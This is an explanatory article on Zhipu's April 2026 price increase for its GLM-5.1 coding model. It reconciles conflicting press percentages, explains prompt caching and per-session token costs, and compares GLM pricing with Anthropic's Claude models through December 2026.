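# Zhipu's GLM-5.1 price increase and the overseas demand for its cheaper mainland coding plans

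## Zhipu, GLM-5.1 and the two ways its models are sold

In April 2026 the Chinese AI company Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.1, a large language model for programming, and raised its prices. Pay-per-use prices rose by 10% or about 40%, depending on which earlier price is used for comparison. The subscription fee for developers outside China roughly doubled. Zhipu's mainland China subscription stayed at its old price, and some foreign developers tried to buy it instead, through Chinese payment channels and resellers.

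### The company and its storefronts

Zhipu is a spinoff of Tsinghua University in Beijing (Mo and Chen, *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*, Reuters, March 2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) traces it to the Knowledge Engineering Group in the university's computer science department. The company dates its founding to 2019. GLM, the name of its model series, stands for General Language Model.

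Chinese customers know the company as Zhipu, and since 2025 it has used the brand Z.ai abroad. It was first listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange as Knowledge Atlas Technology and became Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July 2026, according to HKEX's *Change of Company English Name*.

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It raised HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million), according to The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026), and the first morning's trading valued it at about $7.1 billion, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). The listing matters to the history of Zhipu's prices chiefly because the company now has to publish accounts. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, management reports that it launched the GLM Coding Plan, the subscription at issue, in 2025, that the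 plan had reached more than 242,000 paying developers, and that its price rose by 30% in February 2026. According to the investment analysts at Dolphin Research, Zhipu also raised its pay-by-use prices that month, and raised them again after it released another model, GLM-5-Turbo, in mid-March. April's increase was therefore at least the third of the year for developers who pay by use.

Zhipu sells access to its models through two websites. Z.ai serves customers abroad and charges in dollars, while BigModel, at BigModel.cn, serves customers in China and charges in yuan. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* lists both as ways to access GLM-5.1.

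Online sales through Zhipu's two sites brought in 26.3% of its revenue in 2025, and the rest came from installing models on customers' own premises. The *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* puts the online share at 86.5% for the first half of 2026.

### GLM-5.1 and what it takes to run

A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that providers use to count and bill model use. GLM-5.1 has roughly 750 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but only about 40 billion of them are used to compute any one token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, nearly every layer routes each token through eight of 256 specialist blocks, plus one block that always runs. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a host needs, while the active number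 largely determines how much computing each token takes.

Published parameter counts for GLM-5.1 differ slightly. Zhipu gives 744 billion in its code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, but the released files contain 753,864,139,008, which is why some accounts give 754 billion. Both figures also apply to GLM-5, which Zhipu released in February. SemiAnalysis compared the two models' configuration files and found them identical except for a field that records a software version.

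If GLM-5.1 and GLM-5 have the same size and architecture, a token from either should cost Zhipu about the same to produce on the same machines, so model size would not explain the price increase. Dolphin Research describes GLM-5.1 as GLM-5 after further post-training (the stage in which a developer tunes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text), with a focus on coding.

Zhipu also released GLM-5.1 with open weights under the MIT license, which allows commercial use, so anyone can download the parameters, run the model and sell access to it. Few people can run it at home. Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, an article on the site where Zhipu posts its weights, estimates that GLM-5 needs at least eight of Nvidia's H200 data-center chips, even in a compressed format that uses one byte per parameter. GLM-5.1 has the same dimensions, so it needs the same hardware. The article concludes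 that 99% of users will rent the model rather than run it themselves. For most developers, then, open weights provide a choice of sellers. Other companies can host GLM-5.1 and undercut Zhipu, which puts some limit on what Zhipu can charge for access by the token.

Zhipu promoted GLM-5.1 mainly for its ability to work on long tasks. In its documentation page for the model, *GLM-5.1*, the company states that it can work on a single task for up to eight hours, from planning through testing to a finished result, without human intervention. In one demonstration, Zhipu had the model speed up a vector database, a system that searches large collections for similar items, with no limit on the number of attempts. The model went through more than 600 iterations and made over 6,000 tool calls, which are requests to run outside programs such as tests or searches. The Decoder reports that around the 90th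 iteration, the model switched from searching all the data exhaustively to sorting the entries into clusters. The database eventually reached 21,500 queries per second. The previous best, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was 3,547, but that model had been limited to 50 rounds, so the comparison somewhat favors GLM-5.1.

GLM-5.1 had a thin lead on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark Zhipu promoted most, which gives a model real problems from software projects on GitHub and counts how many it fixes. In Zhipu's tests GLM-5.1 scored 58.4%, against 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5 had scored 55.1%. A lead of about one point would hardly persuade anyone to switch models on its own, but GLM-5.1 was also cheaper. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, Zhipu charged $1.40 per million input tokens after its increase, while Anthropic charged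 $5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.1 ranked a little lower outside coding. According to the same article, it scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. That was the best result for any model with open weights, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, and GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 57. In April, GLM-5.1 could compete with the best American models on programming but trailed them on general reasoning, and it cost a little over a quarter as much as Claude Opus 4.6 per input token.

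That was GLM-5.1's standing at release. GLM-5.2 later raised the SWE-Bench Pro score to 62.1%, GLM-5.3 followed in August, and GLM-5.4 is the current model as of December 2026. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that Coding Plan subscribers got GLM-5.4 on 23 November. Customers who pay by the token got it on 2 December at the previous model's price, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

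### The release dates

Accounts disagree about when GLM-5.1 came out because Zhipu released it in stages. According to Dolphin Research, Zhipu opened the model to all Coding Plan subscribers on 27 March. It released the weights on 7 April. SemiAnalysis reports that Zhipu had set up the download page on 3 April, but Zhipu announced the release on the 7th, in a post that longform.social reproduces.

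CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* dates the announcement in China to Wednesday, 8 April. The one-day gap may be due to time zones, as Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in April. CnTechPost reports the price increase together with the release of the weights, which places the increase at this last stage. Subscribers had been using GLM-5.1 for eleven days before anyone else could download it.

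### Paying by the token and paying by subscription

Developers can buy GLM-5.1 from Zhipu in two ways. One is through the API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. API customers pay for what they use, at a price per million tokens. Zhipu sets separate prices for input (the text the customer sends), output (the text the model writes) and cached input. Cached input is text that Zhipu's servers have already processed in an earlier request, and it costs less.

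The other way is a coding plan, a flat-fee subscription that lets programming tools use the model up to a quota. Amplifying's *ZCode*, a profile of Zhipu's own programming tool, listed three sizes of plan in November 2026, Lite, Pro and Max, and noted that subscribers can also use their plan in other companies' tools. Zhipu tuned GLM-5.1 for two of those tools, Claude Code and OpenClaw. The overseas plan is the version sold in dollars on Z.ai, and the mainland plan is the version sold in yuan on BigModel.

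Many developers reach the API through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many model hosts and displays their prices side by side. Zhipu used it to test GLM-5, which appeared there free of charge on 6 February, a few days before its release, under the name Pony Alpha and without naming its maker. The model handled over 40 billion tokens on its first day. CnTechPost also found April's 10% price increase on OpenRouter. Coding plans have no public price per token, so their real cost to a developer is harder to compare.

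A flat fee is appealing because input tokens add up quickly over a conversation. Suppose someone asks a model five questions of 200 tokens each and gets five answers of 500 tokens each. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the chat program has to resend the whole conversation every time. The first request contains 200 tokens, the second 900, and the fifth 3,000. The five requests total 8,000 input tokens.

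Now take a coding agent, a program that lets the model read files, edit them and run tests by itself until the job is finished. Suppose that it starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and source code, and that every step adds 1,000 more: the model's latest action and whatever came back from it. The agent, too, resends everything at each step. Over 50 steps its input comes to

50 × 20,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2,225,000 tokens.

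The agent session uses about 280 times as many input tokens as the chat, even though its full record is only 70,000 tokens long. At $1.40 per million tokens, the input costs about a cent for the chat and about $3.12 for the agent. Input grows faster than the number of steps because the sum in parentheses grows with the square of that number. A 100-step job takes 6,950,000 tokens, more than three times as many as a 50-step job.

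The discount on cached input lowers these bills considerably, because most of what an agent sends is text that the provider has just processed. But the example is also modest, since GLM-5.1 accepts up to 200,000 tokens in a single request and the database run described by The Decoder involved over 6,000 tool calls. If each call had required a new request averaging 50,000 tokens, that task would have used 300 million input tokens, which would cost $420 at the full rate. On a coding plan, the developer would have paid only the subscription fee for as much of that work as the quota allowed.

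## What the 10% price increase was measured against

Zhipu introduced its price of $1.40 per million input tokens in April 2026, and press reports put the increase at 8% to about 40%. CnTechPost took its figure of "another 10%" from OpenRouter and did not give the earlier price. Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Raises Prices by Another 10% and Releases GLM-5.1, Stock Surges!* (2026), published the same day, repeated the 10% figure and added that GLM-5.1 cost 8% to 17% more than March's GLM-5-Turbo. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* put the increase at roughly 40% over the model's predecessor.

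These reports do not necessarily contradict one another, because the percentage depends on which earlier price is used for comparison. GLM-5.1's output price of $4.40 is 10% above $4.00, 37.5% above $3.20 and 100% above $2.20, and Zhipu had a model on sale at each of those prices.

### Zhipu's list prices

The *Pricing* page of Zhipu's documentation listed these dollar prices per million tokens for its recent programming models in May 2026. The last column shows how much more GLM-5.1 costs than each older model for input, cached input and output, in that order.

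| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Extra cost of GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | $0.60 | $0.11 | $2.20 | 133%, 136%, 100% |
| GLM-5 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $3.20 | 40%, 30%, 37.5% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | $1.20 | $0.24 | $4.00 | 16.7%, 8.3%, 10% |
| GLM-5.1 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | – |

Wallstreetcn and DeepLearning.AI both calculated the increase correctly, but from different starting prices. Wallstreetcn's range matches the GLM-5-Turbo row, where increases ran from 8% for cached input to 17% for ordinary input. DeepLearning.AI's 40% matches the GLM-5 row for ordinary input and output, but cached input rose by only 30%.

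The two sets of percentages also fit together as steps. GLM-5-Turbo's input price was 20% above GLM-5's, and GLM-5.1's was 16.7% above GLM-5-Turbo's. Multiplying the steps gives the whole climb:

1.20 × 1.167 = 1.40, or 40%.

The output price rose 25% in March and another 10% in April, for a total increase of 37.5% over GLM-5. The 10% figure covers only the April increase because it is measured from GLM-5-Turbo.

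The percentage increase in a customer's bill depends on the mix of tokens and falls between the smallest and largest of the three percentages. For example, a job with 1 million new input tokens, 10 million cached ones and 200,000 output tokens costs $3.64 on GLM-5, $4.40 on GLM-5-Turbo and $4.88 on GLM-5.1 at list price. If GLM-5.1 needs the same number of tokens to finish the job, switching to it adds 34% to the GLM-5 bill and 11% to the GLM-5-Turbo bill.

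GLM-5 is the better baseline for most purposes, since GLM-5.1 is a further-trained version of it. GLM-5-Turbo was more of a side product. According to GMT8 Press' *Adjustment of the prices of some products* (2026), Zhipu optimized it for the agent program OpenClaw and did not release its weights, making it the company's first closed model since 2025. A developer moving from GLM-5 to its direct successor had to pay 40% more for input. The lower range is right only for developers who had already moved to GLM-5-Turbo, or for investors who want to know how far Zhipu's top price had moved since March.

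### Where the 10% may have come from

The simplest explanation for the 10% figure is that it compares output prices, which were $4.00 for GLM-5-Turbo and $4.40 for GLM-5.1, a difference of exactly 10%. This would also fit the word "another", since GLM-5-Turbo already cost more than GLM-5. But this is an inference, because neither CnTechPost nor Wallstreetcn gave the two prices behind the figure. Wallstreetcn also described the increase as covering input tokens and several other charges, which would be an odd way to describe a change in the output price alone.

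Another possibility is that a reporter mistook a 10% discount on OpenRouter for a 10% increase. On 10 April, Price Per Token's *GLM 5.1 API Pricing 2026* (2026) listed GLM-5.1 at $1.26 for input and $3.96 for output, with Zhipu as the only seller. Both prices are exactly 10% below Zhipu's list prices, although cached input was still at the full $0.26. In mid-April, LLM Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter, showed the same input and output prices on its page *GLM-5.1*, with the label "10% off", and took 10% off cached input as well. OpenRouter may have shown a similar label on 8 April.

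The discount also weakens the first explanation. If OpenRouter was already displaying $1.26 for input and $3.96 for output on 8 April, input was 5% more expensive than GLM-5-Turbo's $1.20 and output was 1% cheaper than its $4.00, so comparing the two models would not have shown a 10% increase. The end of such a discount doesn't explain the figure either, because a rise from $1.26 to $1.40 is 11.1%.

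A launch discount would not have been unusual. GLM-5-Turbo opened on 15 March at $0.96 and $3.20, according to OpenRouter's page for the model, *Z.ai* (2026). Those prices were 20% below list. By 26 March OpenRouter had it at the full $1.20 and $4.00, a 25% increase in eleven days, although Zhipu's list prices had not changed.

The 10% seems more likely to come from the output price, because comparing output prices gives an actual increase, while the other reading assumes that someone made a mistake. The available listings do not settle the question, because they date from after the press reports and OpenRouter's prices can change from day to day.

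### A dearer new model

Zhipu kept GLM-5, which developers were already using, at its old price. GMT8 Press reported in March that GLM-5-Turbo cost 20% more than GLM-5, which is consistent with an input price of $1.00 for GLM-5 then. Zhipu still listed GLM-5 at $1.00 in May, after the April increase, and OpenRouter gave its undiscounted price as $1.00 and $3.20 on 5 December. Developers could have kept using GLM-5 at the old rate all year, or paid $0.60 and $1.92 through the cheapest host on OpenRouter in December.

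In April, Zhipu set a higher price for its new flagship. Customers who wanted the company's best model had to pay more, just as they would after a price increase. Other customers were unaffected, which is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "raised prices" when it refers to the API.

The ambiguity also affects how many increases people count. Wallstreetcn called April's at least the second of 2026, counting February's subscription increase but not the March step. Dolphin Research treats the March step as a price increase, so its count is higher.

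### GLM-5.1 on OpenRouter after April

Other companies also host GLM-5.1, and the price at the top of OpenRouter's page fell steadily after the release:

| Date in 2026 | Input | Output | Below Zhipu's list (input, output) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | $1.26 | $3.96 | 10%, 10% | Price Per Token |
| 28 April | $1.05 | $3.50 | 25%, 20% | OpenRouter |
| 23 May | $0.98 | $3.08 | 30%, 30% | OpenRouter |
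| 25 August | $0.966 | $3.036 | 31%, 31% | OpenRouter |
| 23 November | $0.8988 | $2.825 | 36%, 36% | OpenRouter |

By late May, a developer could get GLM-5.1 on OpenRouter for slightly less than Zhipu's list price for GLM-5, so customers willing to use the cheapest host no longer paid the April increase.

Zhipu's list price did not fall. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), which covers the prices Zhipu itself posts on OpenRouter, still listed GLM-5.1 at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output on 11 October. It is less clear whether Zhipu offered discounts in the spring. LLM Reference's *GLM-5.1 on OpenRouter* (2026) attributed prices of $0.98 and $3.08 to Zhipu on 25 May, when Zhipu's own price list had $1.40 and $4.40. Zhipu may have offered 30% off only through OpenRouter, or LLM Reference may have mistaken another host's price for Zhipu's. In the same comparison, Fireworks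 AI and Vercel charged the full list price and Novita AI charged two cents less for input, so not every host offered a substantial discount.

The price at the top of the page also exaggerates how much cheaper GLM-5.1 became. Eleven companies offered the model on OpenRouter in late November, at input prices from $0.8988 to $1.401. The host with the lowest price handled only 13% of the tokens. About half went through hosts that charged Zhipu's list price of $4.40 for output, including the most popular host. Developers may have had reasons to pay more, such as speed. The cheapest host produced 64 tokens per second, while the fastest, which charged the full list price, produced 106.

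Mistaking one host's price for the developer's can lead to reports of an increase that never happened. In November, overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Zhipu had raised the price of GLM-5.3 from $0.0699 to $0.084 for input and from $1.40 to $3.60 for output, a 157% increase in the output price. Two weeks later, OpenRouter's page listed both pairs of prices, as the rates of different hosts. Most probably, the page had put a different host at the top on the day of the reported increase. Zhipu's own list prices for GLM-5.3 were $1.40 for input, many times the supposed new input price, and $4.40 for output.

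GLM-5.3 is also an example of how quickly a market can form around open weights. On 18 August, OpenRouter had one host for it, which charged Zhipu's list price. By 29 November there were 49 standard offers, with input prices from about 7 cents to $2.10, and the cheapest of them handled 31% of the tokens. Others matched Zhipu's prices, including Cloudflare, which runs the model on its own network and charges $1.40 for input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output.

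### List prices since April

Zhipu has kept its flagship price at the level it set in April. Vantage's October figures list GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 at $1.40 and $4.40, the same as GLM-5.1. List prices for the older GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and GLM-5-Turbo were also the same in October as in May.

Prices in yuan followed the same course. 吕 (2026) reported in Yicai's *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* that GLM-5.2's mainland API price was 8 yuan per million input tokens and 28 yuan per million output tokens. At the exchange rate CnTechPost used in April, those prices are about $1.17 and $4.10, or 16% and 7% less than the dollar prices. Mainland customers who pay by the token therefore have a modest price advantage, much smaller than the gap between the two subscriptions.

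IT之家 reported that GLM-5.4 kept its predecessor's API price, but the announcement was about Zhipu's mainland platform, where it implies prices of 8 and 28 yuan. If Zhipu also left its overseas prices unchanged, they are still $1.40 and $4.40, eight months and three flagship models after GLM-5.1.

In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model in the series, which has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them for each token, less than half as many as GLM-5.1 uses. According to 智东西's *连夜实测智谱GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), it cost 0.8 yuan for input, 0.23 yuan for cached input and 2.8 yuan for output, with half off for a limited time. Vantage lists its dollar prices as $0.15 and $0.50. The regular price was a tenth of GLM-5.3's, which would be a 90% cut. The 97.5% cut in the article's headline matches only the article's comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, another company's model, which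 cost 40 times as much.

Zhipu then released a faster version, GLM-5.3-FlashX, on 18 September. 证券时报's *智谱发布GLM-5.3-FlashX 扩算力、提速度、提定价* reported that it cost 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash and ran up to five times as fast. In October it cost $0.37 for input and $1.25 for output. As in April, the higher price came with a new model, and the existing one stayed on sale.

Zhipu may soon raise its flagship price. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that Zhipu's management expected to release GLM-5.5 in December, with about 3 trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as the base model Zhipu had been using. A model that large would need more hardware to run, which would give Zhipu a reason it did not have in April to charge more.

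## Cached tokens and the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6

CnTechPost reported that after the April increase, cached input tokens for GLM-5.1 cost nearly as much "in coding scenarios" as those for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model from the American company Anthropic. It called this the first time a Chinese model had matched leading foreign companies' prices in an important use. The claim is close to correct for cached input, which makes up most of a coding agent's bill. But Sonnet 4.6's other prices were two to three and a half times as high as GLM-5.1's, so a typical coding session was still much cheaper on GLM-5.1.

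### How prompt caching works

A language model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token it reads and uses them again when it processes later tokens. These results depend only on the token and the text before it, so if two requests begin with the same 50,000 tokens, the results for those tokens are the same. With prompt caching, a server keeps the results from the first request and can skip most of that work on the second.

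According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the server checks whether it has recently stored results for a request's opening text, known as the prefix. If it has, it reuses them and processes only the rest of the request. Otherwise, it processes the whole request and stores the results for next time.

The prefix has to match exactly. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, a change anywhere in the prefix forces the server to recompute everything after the change. Resending a fully cached 60,000-token conversation to GLM-5.1 costs about 1.6 cents. If one word changes 10,000 tokens from the start, the server can reuse only the tokens before it, and the request costs about 7.3 cents.

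Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, therefore puts text that rarely changes, such as its instructions, at the start of each request and adds new messages at the end. When someone edits a file that the model has already read, Claude Code leaves the old copy in the conversation and appends a note about the change. Switching models halfway through a session still breaks the match, because each model has its own cache, and the developer pays the full input price for the whole conversation once. Replacing a long conversation with a summary also breaks the match, although the new conversation is much shorter.

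Stored entries expire because they take up a lot of memory. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026), whose tests included two commercial coding agents, estimates that the reusable text in its coding-agent workloads would occupy 3 to 134 gigabytes with GLM-4.7, an older Zhipu model. By default, Anthropic keeps an entry for five minutes and restarts the clock for free whenever a request uses it. Customers can pay more to keep entries for an hour.

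### Cache hit rates in coding work

The cache hit rate is the share of input tokens billed at the cached price. It tends to be high for coding agents because each step adds only a little to a long conversation. In the earlier 50-step example, only 69,000 of the 2,225,000 input tokens are new. If the server has cached the rest, the hit rate is 96.9%, and the input charge on GLM-5.1 falls from $3.12 to about 66 cents.

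Coding tools make far more requests than chat programs. *CacheWise* (2026), which analyzes logs from people using Claude Code on open-source projects, found that coding sessions had orders of magnitude more turns than the workloads in earlier datasets. Each turn is another opportunity to reuse stored results.

Measured cache hit rates are close to the one in the example. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, between September 2025 and June 2026. The cache supplied 95.7% of the input tokens. The median request contained about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 uncached ones, and the model wrote 214 tokens in reply.

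Most misses came after a person had paused to read, think or leave the desk. The hit rate was 97.5% for requests that followed a tool's result, which usually comes back within seconds, but 84.4% for requests that followed a message from the user. Misses began to appear once a session had been idle for more than five minutes, and after an hour almost every request missed. Because of these misses, only 19% of the tokens the servers processed afresh were new messages or tool results. The rest had already appeared in the conversation.

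A provider could avoid many of these misses by storing results for longer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping entries for an hour instead of five minutes would raise the achievable hit rate from about 94% to 98.6%, but require about 2.7 times as much storage for idle sessions.

The developers in the sample were the researchers themselves, and none of the sessions used GLM-5.1. Zhipu's hit rates could be lower or higher, depending on how long it keeps stored results, which its price page does not specify. Still, hit rates are high mainly because of how coding agents work, which is much the same whichever model they use. A rate above 90% is a reasonable assumption for GLM-5.1 as long as the developer does not take many long breaks.

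### How close the cached prices were

Anthropic's *Pricing* page confirms that Sonnet 4.6 costs $0.30 per million cached input tokens, and Zhu and colleagues recorded the same rate in June. GLM-5.1's $0.26 was 13% lower. The other prices were much further apart:

| Charge per million tokens | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5.1 as a share of Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.26 | $0.30 | 87% |
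| Fresh input, without caching | $1.40 | $3.00 | 47% |
| Fresh input, stored for reuse | $1.40 | $3.75 | 37% |
| Output | $4.40 | $15.00 | 29% |

The third row applies to fresh input in a coding session. Anthropic charges 25% more than the ordinary input price to cache text for five minutes, and double that price, or $6.00, to cache it for an hour. Zhipu's *Pricing* page lists no charge for writing to the cache. In May, the page listed cache storage as free for a limited time, so Zhipu may start charging for it later.

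The cached prices were close because Anthropic gives a larger discount on cached text. It takes 90% off the ordinary input price of Sonnet 4.6, while Zhipu takes about 81% off GLM-5.1's. With a 90% discount, GLM-5.1's cached price would have been 14 cents, less than half of Sonnet's.

The April increase also played only a small part, since GLM-5-Turbo's cached price was already 80% of Sonnet 4.6's, although GLM-5's was only 67%.

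Zhipu's yuan prices may explain the claim better than its dollar prices. Its mainland price list had two bands for GLM-5.1, with higher prices for requests of 32,000 input tokens or more. CnTechPost's phrase "in coding scenarios" may refer to the upper band, because coding requests are usually long. In Zhu and colleagues' data, more than three quarters of requests contained over 32,000 cached tokens.

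The claim that the cached price is close to Sonnet 4.6's does not fit the lower price band. Alibaba Cloud, which also sells the model in China, lists a cached price of 1.2 yuan for requests of up to 32,000 tokens on its page *GLM-5.1*. At the exchange rate CnTechPost used, 6.8275 yuan to the dollar, that is about 18 cents, or 59% of Sonnet 4.6's price. This comparison assumes that Zhipu's own rate for short requests was similar.

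A cached price of 2.05 yuan would have equaled Sonnet's 30 cents. Zhipu later charged 2 yuan, or 29.3 cents, for cached input to GLM-5.2. If it charged the same for long requests to GLM-5.1 in April, the two cached prices were 2% apart. This is an inference, because CnTechPost did not give the prices it compared, but a 2-yuan price fits the wording of the claim better than the dollar price does.

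### The cost of one session

The bill for a session on the API has three parts:

cost = fresh input × fresh price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

Take a session with 1 million fresh input tokens, 9 million cached ones and 100,000 output tokens, for a hit rate of 90%. With the token counts in millions, the two bills are:

GLM-5.1: 1 × $1.40 + 9 × $0.26 + 0.1 × $4.40 = $4.18

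Sonnet 4.6: 1 × $3.75 + 9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $15.00 = $7.95

GLM-5.1 costs 53% as much as Sonnet 4.6, although its price for cached input is 87% of Sonnet's. Of the $3.77 difference, $2.35 comes from fresh input, $1.06 from output and only $0.36 from cached input.

The result depends on the cache hit rate. The next table changes only the share of input tokens read from the cache and keeps the total at 10 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens.

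| Cache hit rate | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5.1 as a share of Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.74 | $21.75 | 40% |
| 90% | $4.18 | $7.95 | 53% |
| 98% | $3.27 | $5.19 | 63% |

As the hit rate rises, the cached price has more weight and the gap between the two bills narrows, but GLM-5.1 remains cheaper. Even if every input token came from the cache, GLM-5.1 would cost $3.04 and Sonnet 4.6 would cost $4.50, because of the difference in output prices.

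The sessions in TraceLab had about 34,000 output tokens for every 10 million input tokens, roughly a third as many as in the example. With that mix and the measured cache hit rate of 95.7%, GLM-5.1 would cost 65% as much as Sonnet 4.6.

These figures also support CnTechPost's decision to look at the cached price. Zhu and colleagues calculated that cached input made up 59.5% of the cost of their sessions at Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices, compared with 29.2% for fresh input and 11.2% for output. At GLM-5.1's prices, cached input would make up about 77% of the cost of the same mix of tokens, because Zhipu discounts it less. For a GLM-5.1 customer with a high cache hit rate, a change of a few cents in the cached price affects the bill more than a much larger change in the output price.

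The charge for writing to the cache noticeably affects the comparison. If Sonnet 4.6 charged its ordinary input price of $3.00 for cache writes, the 90% session would cost $7.20, and GLM-5.1 would cost 58% as much. With one-hour storage, the session would cost $10.20 on Sonnet 4.6, and GLM-5.1 would cost 41% as much. The five-minute rate is the best one to use when comparing prices for an API customer, because Claude Code uses it by default for customers who pay by the token.

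Pausing long enough for the cache to expire also costs more on Sonnet 4.6. Resending a 100,000-token conversation while it is cached costs 2.6 cents on GLM-5.1 and 3 cents on Sonnet 4.6. After the cache expires, it costs 14 cents on GLM-5.1 and 37.5 cents on Sonnet 4.6.

Without caching, the same session would cost $14.44 on GLM-5.1 and $31.50 on Sonnet 4.6, so a 90% hit rate saves 71% and 75% respectively. Both savings are within the 41% to 80% range that *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured on long agent tasks across four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

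Developers who use an intermediary may not get these savings. According to Anthropic's guide to caching in Claude Code, some intermediaries remove the markers that tell its servers what to store. The request still succeeds, but Anthropic bills the entire conversation as uncached input at every turn. Claude Code can also send requests to another company's model, in which case the cache is on the servers that handle those requests. A developer who uses Claude Code with GLM-5.1 therefore depends on the cache of Zhipu or another host.

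### Price per token and price per task

All of these comparisons assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which may not be true. A model that reasons at greater length, or takes more attempts to fix a bug, can cost more per finished task even if its price per token is lower. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, argues that this has made price per token a poor basis for comparison.

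For the session, GLM-5.1 would have to use 90% more tokens of every kind than Sonnet 4.6 to cost as much at a 90% hit rate, and 59% more at a 98% hit rate. Differences of that size are possible between models, so GLM-5.1's lower prices alone do not prove that it was cheaper for a particular job.

The best available measurements are for the two models' successors. Willison reproduces Artificial Analysis's figures for the total cost of running its benchmark at each model's maximum reasoning setting, which were $2,503 for GLM-5.3 and $7,260 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. GLM-5.3 cost about a third as much, even though Anthropic had by then reduced its prices well below those of Sonnet 4.6.

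List prices do not fully explain that gap. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2.50 for fresh input with five-minute storage, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. Each price is at most 2.3 times GLM-5.3's corresponding price, but the benchmark cost 2.9 times as much to run. If Artificial Analysis paid these rates, Sonnet 5.5 must have used more tokens.

One likely reason is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. According to Anthropic's price page, Claude models from version 4.7 on use a new tokenizer that produces about 30% more tokens for the same text, while Sonnet 4.6 still uses the old one. A million tokens therefore hold less text on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 4.6, so price per token is an unreliable way to compare even two Claude models.

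The benchmark result is evidence against the idea that Zhipu's models lose their price advantage by using more tokens. It is weaker evidence about GLM-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6, because both models have changed since the benchmark was run. The benchmark also measures the cost of attempting a set of questions, whether or not the answers were right, so it leaves out the cost of paying again to redo a failed task.

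### Cached prices at the end of 2026

Since April, Anthropic has made its cached input much cheaper. Zhipu has not, and on 3 December the price tracker ModelIndex listed GLM-5.4 at the same dollar prices as GLM-5.1, in *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Anthropic used to charge 10% of the ordinary input price for cached input on every model. Its newer documentation from Anthropic sets the share at 5% for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and 2.5% for Fable 5.2. Together with the prices Willison reports for OpenAI's and Google's models, that gives the following comparison per million tokens:

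| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, scheduled from 1 December | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |

Zhipu now charges more for cached input than Anthropic does for any of the three Claude models in the table, including Fable 5.2, whose ordinary input price is nearly six times Zhipu's. Zhipu's cached price is 2.6 times that of Sonnet 5.5.

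The session with a 90% hit rate would cost $4.18 on GLM-5.4 and $4.40 on Sonnet 5.5, again with five-minute storage. If both models use the same number of tokens, Sonnet 5.5 becomes cheaper at a hit rate of about 92%, which is below the rate Zhu and colleagues measured. At 98%, Sonnet 5.5 costs $2.48 and GLM-5.4 costs $3.27. Adding 30% to Sonnet 5.5's token counts to allow for its new tokenizer raises its cost to $5.72 at a 90% hit rate and $3.22 at 98%. GLM-5.4 is still cheaper at 90%, and the two cost almost the same at 98%.

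In April, CnTechPost described Zhipu's and Anthropic's prices as nearly equal. That is therefore closer to true now for whole sessions, but mainly because Anthropic cut its prices. Artificial Analysis's results suggest that GLM may still be cheaper per task.

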